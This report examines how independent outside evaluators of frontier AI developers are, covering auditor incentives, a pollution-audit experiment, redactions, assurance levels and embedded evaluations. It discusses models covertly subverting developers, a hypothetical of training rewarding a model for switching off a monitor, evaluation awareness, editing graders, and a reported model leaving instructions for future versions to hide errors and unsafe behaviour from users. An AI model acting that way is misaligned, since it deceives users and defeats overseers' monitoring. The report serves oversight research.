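Most of the legitimate reasons for notice concern who is coming and what equipment they need, and don't require the developer to know which records the auditor will choose. A contract could settle background checks, secure devices and data formats months ahead, and give staff a few weeks to prepare for technical interviews. The auditor would choose which dates and systems to examine only after arriving, from logs the developer had already agreed to keep.

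## Who selects and pays the auditor, and who controls the report

Even in an unannounced audit, an auditor who finds a failure must decide whether and how to report it. The developer usually chose the auditor, may be paying it, and will decide whether to invite it back. The developer may also have a contractual right to cut material from the report or block its publication. A failure can therefore go unreported after the auditor finds it, and readers cannot tell a report that omits it from one by an auditor who found nothing.

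### Reasons to leave a failure out

An auditor that depends on clients' fees has a reason to keep them happy. Even one that charges nothing may need the developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two recent bills on AI auditors, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. An auditor who has spent weeks with helpful engineers may also like them and not want to embarrass them.

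A simple model helps to compare the remedies. Let *V* be the value of the auditor's relationship with the developer, and *r* the amount by which a critical report raises the chance of losing it. Let *b* be the chance that someone else exposes an omission, and *L* what the auditor would then lose. An auditor who cares only about its own interests will report the failure if:

*b* × *L* > *r* × *V*

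If an auditor's relationship with a developer is worth $2 million and a critical report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, candour costs the auditor $600,000 on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the auditor must stand to lose more than $12 million from exposure before honesty is the more profitable choice. At a 20% chance, the threshold falls to $3 million. Most auditors also care about the truth and their reputation, but a good system doesn't rely entirely on those motives.

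Credit ratings provide some evidence that the value of the client relationship matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

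### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also ran the strongest experiment on this problem. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its pollution, and report to the state regulator.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the rules looked strict in other ways. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep the same client for only three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was still less than a proper audit would cost for most of them.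 The researchers inferred that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for audits by private firms. Half of the plants, chosen at random, entered a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
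- An independent technical agency backchecked a random sample of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. It measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the chance was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
- At the start of the second year, auditors learned that their pay would depend on how accurate the backchecks showed them to be.

A 20% chance of a backcheck is a stronger deterrent than it may seem. If the agency picks readings independently, it has an 89% chance of checking at least one of an auditor's ten invented readings (1 − 0.8^10).

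The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the same agencies made unannounced backchecks at a random sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems. The table gives the results. A standard deviation measures how widely pollution readings usually vary. The figures for the reformed system in the first two rows are derived from the differences that Duflo and colleagues report.

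| Measure | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |
| How far auditors' readings fell below the backchecks | 0.30 standard deviations | About 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Average pollution after the experiment | Comparison level | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Under the old system, many false readings were just below the legal limit, perhaps because auditors expected much lower readings to attract more attention.

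Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives largely overcame whatever loyalty the auditors felt to their clients. This is some evidence against other researchers' theory that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

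The researchers measured pollution at all the plants about six months after the last audit visit and found that it had fallen most at the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and so gave them the most reason to cut pollution once auditors began to report truthfully.

The researchers introduced the four changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments had a separate effect. They also mention a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. This suggests that paying auditors well would achieve little if nobody checked their work.

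### Which parts carry over to AI

The 29% figure can't be used to estimate how often AI auditors hide failures. Auditors in Gujarat often seem not to have taken the measurements at all, whereas METR has published reviews that criticise its host. The mechanism applies to AI audits better than the figure does. In the model above, random assignment reduces *r*, because a plant cannot dismiss an auditor it did not choose. Backchecks raise *b*, and a decent fee and accuracy payments raise *L*.

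**Payment from a central pool** is the easiest part to copy. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, proposes that companies and governments fund evaluators jointly. She compares the current system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed her proposal. With a pool, evaluators would no longer have to stay silent to protect their fees, but they would still need developers to give them access.

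**Random assignment** needs several auditors who can do the same job. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems, and they specialise. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, could not simply take over METR's work on agents. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own auditors. Even if only one organisation is qualified, a regulator or the pool's administrators could make the choice instead, so that the developer could not replace an auditor it disliked.

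Each client is also more valuable to an auditor because there are so few AI developers. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant as a client had hundreds of others to approach, but an evaluator that lost one of the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report would lose a quarter of that group, and perhaps its only way to study a particular model.

**Backchecks** suit some AI measurements better than others. A second evaluator could rerun a capability test on the same model version, test a company's monitoring software with another set of attacks, or label a random sample of the transcripts the first evaluator read. But a second evaluator cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. It can only examine the first evaluator's reasoning, and the two may honestly disagree. Models also change or go out of use within weeks, so the developer would have to preserve the version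 the first evaluator tested.

**Paying for accuracy** is harder still. In Gujarat, the backcheck gave a figure to judge the auditor against. An auditor who rates an AI system's risk as "low" may not be proved wrong for years, if ever. Paying for each failure found would encourage false alarms. A pool could instead base pay on how many planted errors an auditor caught and how many sound systems it wrongly flagged.

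Of the study's results, the drop in pollution is the least certain to carry over to AI. The plants cleaned up because a regulator could fine or close them. When a developer volunteers for an audit, the pressure to act on the findings has to come from customers, investors, staff or public opinion. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other sectors.

### Who funds the evaluators

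According to ETV Bharat, METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of free tokens from OpenAI.

That sum is small compared with METR's recent funding commitments of around $71 million in six months, or almost $12 million a month. METR could probably have bought the credits itself, which would have removed one possible conflict of interest. The unusually high limits on how fast the team could use OpenAI's models would have been harder to buy, and Wijk and colleagues say these limits allowed the team to analyse the transcripts quickly. METR therefore depends on developers more for permission to use their models in this way than for money.

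Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, so the wish not to discourage developers affected their drafting. The published report is unflattering to OpenAI, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

Even well-funded evaluators work in small teams. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research is putting six people into OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's team at Anthropic also has six people. If one developer withdrew its invitation, a team of that size could lose months of planned work.

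Companies that evaluate AI for profit have other conflicts of interest. Goodfire, one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, will write its assessments mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. thezvi considers this close to contract work. He also relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but an assessor has more at stake than a fee when the company it assesses might later buy it. Anthropic is working with Faculty, which the consulting company Accenture owns. Readers would need to know how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic to judge that arrangement.

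### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on the developer's staff, who risk more than the auditor. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had all been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says the employees who left had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them attribute their departures to how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already publicly promised evaluators access like an employee's. Balesni says he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, and nobody had a good answer.

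The two accounts may be less contradictory than they sound. The researchers could have broken a rule by telling evaluators something the evaluators needed to know. To judge whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly, an outsider would have to read the rule and the messages, and find out how OpenAI had handled similar breaches that did not involve evaluators. If OpenAI had only warned the people responsible for those breaches, the researchers' account would be more plausible.

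Whoever is right, OpenAI's remaining staff know that three colleagues who had worked with outside investigators lost their jobs. An engineer now has good reason to say less when unsure what the rules allow. This matters most for failures that leave no written record, because auditors can learn about those only from people.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research adds another obstacle by barring Apollo from publishing information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But if an employee said that a manager had cancelled a safety test in an unminuted meeting, Apollo might find no other evidence. If OpenAI then refused to confirm the account, readers would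 learn only that it had declined to confirm something.

### Vetoes and redactions

Developers can control a report after the auditor has written it. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. A veto lets the developer stop publication altogether, which a right of redaction does not. The table compares the terms METR has worked under.

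| Report | Developer's control | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Companies approved the release of their information and could leave without public notice | Nothing important beyond what the report notes |
| Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face attack, 26 August | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | All but thirty direct quotations from agents' reasoning, and some figures |
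| Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's risk report, 20 October | Anthropic could veto publication | Nothing |
| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, 5 November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Redaction removed nothing from the October review, even though Anthropic held a veto, but it removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment. This may be because the two reports needed to discuss different amounts of confidential evidence. The October team had read Anthropic's internal version of its risk report, including any passages missing from the public one, but it was mainly judging an argument that Anthropic had already published. In November, METR was writing about unreleased models and how Anthropic trains them. Deeper access improves an auditor's conclusions, but the auditor may be able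 to publish only a small share of its evidence.

A veto can do harm that does not appear in the table, because the table omits blocked reports. Suppose auditors write ten reviews of a developer, four of them critical, and the developer blocks two of the critical ones. The public sees eight reviews, two of them critical, so the critical share falls from 40% to 25%. Even a veto that the developer never uses may lead an auditor to soften its draft. Some of this harm disappears if the contract allows the auditor to announce that the developer blocked its report.

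Anthropic has since begun to loosen its control over some evaluators' reports. It cannot veto the findings of the METR team now working inside the company, and can demand only narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and only those in the lowest tier will need its approval to publish.

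SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, in which Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its screening classifier. An outside view of that safeguard would be particularly valuable, but Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

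Transluce will not be allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same rule had applied to the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could have published very little, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model.

### How to read a redaction summary statement

METR begins many of its reports with a redaction summary statement, which says whether the developer removed anything important. The Hugging Face report says that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The Frontier Risk Report has a similar sentence about all four companies.

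Because of the word "additional," the statement can be true even if the report has important cuts, as long as they are described elsewhere in it. The private report that Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the team paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also withheld some figures about the size of the transcripts.

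The statement covers only what the developer removed. It does not cover changes of wording or material the auditor never saw, such as the training records that were outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI gave feedback beyond its redactions, and Wijk and colleagues edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Such edits can correct mistakes or make a text fairer, but they can also make a serious finding sound minor. Publishing the draft alongside the final version, with only the confidential passages removed from both, would let readers judge the edits.

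The auditor decides which redactions were "important", and the developer may have helped to word the descriptions of them. A statement about redactions is still much better than none, because without one a reader cannot tell whether a poorly supported argument is due to weak evidence or heavy redaction.

Auditors can also mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), the reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had cut from its public risk report, and they tried to indicate each place where non-public evidence informed their conclusions. Readers can then accept the arguments that rest on public evidence and treat the others with more caution.

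### The November redactions

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It allowed METR to disclose the removals and include a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. This was difficult because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

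Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. He added that publishing them could give other companies "a roadmap", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but thought Anthropic was right to make them.

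METR wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal." Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR concedes the report is not transparent about its evidence. This reliance on METR's judgment matters more because the evidence was unclear. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

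For example, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw no convincing sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop the acceleration within a year, but its view had changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in the conclusion. If the analysis had not been redacted, other researchers might have spotted a bottleneck that METR had missed.

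Anthropic does not seem to have used its redactions to hide criticism. METR was able to publish its view that the company's public risk report had understated how much its progress was accelerating. This counts in Anthropic's favour, particularly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. But the sale also makes its motives harder to judge. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a less careful company, but keeping it secret also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions would be justified by safety alone.

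Anthropic could allow more checking without publishing a roadmap. A second evaluator could read all 100 pages under a confidentiality agreement and state publicly whether it agreed with METR. Anthropic could also set a date for releasing the material, since the methods that speed up research in 2026 will probably be less useful to competitors a year or two later. McCandlish said the company was still weighing the arguments, but gave no date.

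The UK Parliament's business, innovation, science and trade committee asked for the full text in a letter of 27 November. The committee had earlier questioned executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as LBC reported in *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Publishing the text would defeat the purpose of the redactions, but the committee could read it in confidence, with technical advisers who have no ties to Anthropic or METR, and report whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

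### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a response to AI companies' promises to bring in outside evaluators. The signatories want evaluators to be independent of the developer and have full editorial control, and want companies to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise. They also ask for protection against retaliation, access equal to that of highly privileged employees, and openness about methods, findings and terms. Many signatories, including the heads of Transluce and AVERI, work for evaluators and would benefit from these terms. The conditions may still be right, and the recent cases provide a way to test them.

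METR meets most of the independence condition. No AI developer owns or governs it, it takes no fee that could depend on its findings, and it discloses the free credits it receives. But an evaluator does not have full editorial control if the developer can veto its report, so the October review and Anthropic's lowest tier fail the condition. It is unclear whether Goodfire and Accenture have "other significant commercial business", because the letter does not define the term.

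OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and gave each a different subject. This brings in a wide range of expertise, but the organisations can hardly check each other's findings because no two of them will measure the same thing. The signatories also want evaluators to publish their disagreements with each other, which would require OpenAI to give at least two of them the same question and the same evidence.

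The letter's transparency condition allows redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's two reasons for its November redactions fit under intellectual property and public safety, so the company could argue that it met most of the condition while removing most of the best evidence. It would fail on the time limit. The condition is less strict because the letter doesn't say who decides whether an interest is critical. At present the developer decides, and the evaluator can at most object in public.

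OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to reconcile with the letter, because it covers all such results, whether or not they contain a secret. Apollo's terms are closer to what the signatories want. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

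**Protection against retaliation.** The signatories want evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions to be protected from vindictive lawsuits and loss of funding. Donations already give METR much of the second protection. Neither protection would stop a developer from quietly inviting a different evaluator next time. A multi-year contract that the developer could end only for stated reasons would help.

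This condition also covers only the evaluators, but the people who lost their jobs at OpenAI were employees. The signatories ask for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but employees are unlikely to be candid if they could be dismissed for it and haven't been told clearly what they may say. A developer could reduce that fear by stating in writing that staff may answer any question within an audit's scope, and by letting an outsider review any later dismissal of someone who did.

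## Embedded evaluators and levels of assurance

An evaluator that is free to publish can still report only what it had the time and access to see. Many audits so far have been short visits or tests of a nearly finished model. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing a model's final version could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. About 95% of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, which supports Apollo's argument.

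Evaluation awareness is another reason to give evaluators deeper access. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that countering it requires access to a model's internals. Evaluators can then change the activations that encode "this is a test", a technique called steering, and see whether the model behaves worse.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit supports. The scale runs from a time-limited check of particular claims to continuous verification, and each higher level depends less on the auditor trusting the developer. The audit lengths for AAL-2 and AAL-3 in the table are inferred from the work involved.

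| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks; ten for METR's first review of Anthropic | Some non-public material, mostly chosen by the developer | The claims follow from the evidence shown | The evidence is accurate and nothing important is missing |
| AAL-2 | Months | More records, systems and staff across the company | The claims match the company's records and practices | The records are genuine and staff are not colluding to mislead |
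| AAL-3 | Many months | Separate sources that the auditor can check against each other | Deception serious enough to change the findings is unlikely | No deception was good enough to pass every check |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Standing access, including measurements the developer cannot easily fake | The same, for a developer that may be trying hard to cheat | As little as possible |

Suppose a developer runs a safety test that goes badly and leaves it out of its risk report. An AAL-1 auditor learns of the test only by asking the right question and getting an honest answer. An AAL-2 auditor has a fair chance of finding it in the test logs or hearing about it from an employee. If managers have deleted the logs and told staff to keep quiet, an AAL-3 auditor might still notice two days of heavy computer use with no recorded purpose. An AAL-4 auditor would have been watching when the test ran.

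To hide a model, a developer would also have to hide the computing power used to train it. An auditor can check for missing computing power with simple arithmetic. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 9 million chip-days in 90 days. If the developer's records account for 8.1 million, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 900,000.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The technology for the two higher levels is not ready, but they want it to be ready by the time it is needed. AAL-2 would already be a large improvement, because an auditor with genuine records can find oversights like those of 2026 without having to overcome deliberate deception.

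### Testing one safety claim

An assurance level describes how closely an auditor looks, but not what to look for. Apollo Research builds its assessments around claims. The developer states a safety claim, the evaluators try to verify or falsify it, and they publish the result. At OpenAI, Apollo has agreed to test four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. thezvi quotes them:

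- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about training is too vague to test as it stands, so the developer first has to specify which model and training run it covers, and what counts as subversion. For example, a model that edits the program grading its code might be subverting its developer or just cheating. The developer and the evaluator should agree on a definition before anyone sees the data, because afterwards each may prefer the one that suits it.

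The evaluators then look for evidence that the claim is false. In a common method of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the attempts that score above the average more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two switch off a monitor and score 1, while the other six leave it on and score 0. The average is 0.25, so training reinforces switching off the monitor. If all eight had scored 1, training on this task would not have made switching off the monitor more or less likely. The evaluators therefore need the rewards for ordinary attempts as well as suspicious ones. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will provide the results of training runs with rewards and any available written reasoning.

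Finding the suspicious attempts is harder. In an invented example, a training run contains 2 million attempts, and monitoring software flags 4,000. The evaluators read 400 of these at random and judge 60 subversive, which suggests about 600 among all the flagged attempts. They also read 3,000 random unflagged attempts and find none that are subversive. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 unflagged attempts could still be subversive, or about 2,000. The search may therefore have missed more than three times as many cases as it found. To reduce that limit to about 200, the evaluators would have to read 30,000 unflagged attempts and again find none.

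The evaluators can also query checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the model switches off monitors in 2% of tests at an early checkpoint and 9% at a later one, something in the training between them probably encouraged this. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The evaluators could investigate this by checking whether attempts that left such instructions scored better than other attempts at the same tasks.

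One documented case in which training rewarded subversion would falsify the claim as worded, even if that case hardly affected the finished model. A search that found no such cases could only put an upper limit on how common they were. A developer would do better to claim that training rewarded subversion in fewer than, say, 1 in 10,000 attempts, because evidence can support that claim.

Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. Each will cover the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

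The design's weakness is that evaluators may ignore whatever the claims leave out. None of Apollo's four claims concerns how managers responded to a warning, and all four could still be true if on-call staff again let a test continue after an alert. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four embedded assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

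METR has had deeper access than any other outside assessor whose results are public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, there is less time to check that each is safe.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, headcounts, and data on how much code its staff and agents wrote. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, according to thezvi. They agreed that the interviews could cover a wide range of topics but not particularly sensitive ones, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. METR called its pipeline of information "relatively narrow", The Indian Express reports.

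For its main estimate, METR used an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also tried other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models, and almost every version gave a figure of around two.

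METR's overall judgement was less precise than that interval. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries METR's summary in German, explains why the index could mislead in either direction. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved faster on these than on others. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR's team did not fully agree, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the group believed the pace had doubled.

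METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, a pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of that. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The 80% figure rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also seems to fit, because the speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. This evidence is weakened, however, by METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

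Staff estimated that AI had a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and because faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

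The philosopher Toby Ord offers a different explanation for the benchmark scores. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. When he allows for that jump, the speed-up falls to about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. He may be right, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and says the test convinced him it was right.

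### The August claim and the threshold

Anthropic's safety framework sets an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which Rodriguez describes as two years of progress in one. Before its models reach that threshold, Anthropic plans to make them harder to steal and to monitor everything in its AI development. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two and that it had not crossed the threshold.

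For its companion review, METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was therefore only barely true, though a reader could easily have assumed a comfortable margin. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

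METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to say with confidence whether the true figure is above 2. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold also depends on what its speed is compared with. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic as claiming in August that research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. On the simple reading of the 80% share, Anthropic in October was progressing about 1.6 times as fast as it would have without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.2), but almost twice as fast as before. A safety framework with a threshold like this should specify the comparison and what the developer will do when the measurement is too imprecise to show whether the threshold has been crossed.

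Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review and said she personally thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said the same in the documents for its share sale, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. This supports METR's judgement, though METR was assessing the models that existed on 15 July and the filing also covers later ones.

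### What a lighter review would have missed

METR had reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on the same subject in May with much less information. It had the February risk report, a supplementary document, an internal review and written answers to about two dozen questions. METR (2026) identified the right question, which was how far AI could accelerate research before fully automating it, but METR needed the internal data to estimate the answer.

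The two reviews cover different models and dates, so some of the difference between them reflects real progress at Anthropic. It is fairer to compare what outsiders could have concluded in the second half of 2026 with what METR concluded from inside.

| Evidence | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures on code, July | More than 2 times | Output per researcher |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Less than 2 times | Speed of progress |
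| Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times | Speed of progress |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Speed of progress |
| METR's calculation from private numbers for the August report | 1.97 times | Speed of progress |
| METR's November assessment, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Speed of progress |

METR's Thomas Kwa made the July estimate. Anthropic had said its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) worked out what this implied about researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Other METR staff disagreed with him. Even if he was right, progress would not necessarily speed up as much as researchers' output, because experiments also need computing power. If progress depended equally on both, doubling researchers' output alone would speed up progress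 by about 41% (√2 ≈ 1.41).

Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 for the speed of progress is well within METR's interval, so the two estimates are closer than the reaction to METR's report might suggest. An outsider using public documents would have been roughly right about the size of the speed-up, but could not have known whether it was a lasting trend. From public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. METR also had scores for three later models, whose training ended between July and October, and these made that explanation much harder to defend.

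METR's November work still relied on Anthropic's honesty. METR saw far more than it had in May, but Anthropic's staff gathered and explained much of the material. If they had left out a set of results, METR might not have noticed. On this subject, the assessment probably went beyond AAL-1, but it did not meet AAL-2, which requires examining the whole company.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the company promised to admit embedded evaluators and was separate from that promise. The work therefore shows what deep access can reveal, but it can't be used to judge how well Anthropic has kept that promise.

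### Where the commitments stand

METR set out its own terms on 14 October. It asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. METR wants to assess three subjects:

- alignment, by analysing a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment;
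- control, meaning whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them;
- acceleration, meaning how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

A day later, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers office space, company laptops and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The researchers still cannot access customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That is a good start, but it does not guarantee that managers won't find out what each employee told METR.

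OpenAI's four agreements, which it announced on 16 November, are narrower. The table shows both companies' arrangements as of early December 2026. A dash marks a length that this report did not establish.

| Host and evaluator | Subject | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | – | Close to an employee's |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons | – | A narrow review |
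| Anthropic, Faculty | Model tests, attacks on safeguards, alignment | – | Early stage |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Covert subversion | Four months | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| OpenAI, METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, tests and results |
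| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | – | Analysis of models' internals |

OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope. Transluce's planned follow-up would cover how test results influence decisions to release models. That would give at least one evaluator a closer look at the management decisions that outsiders have so far been unable to examine.

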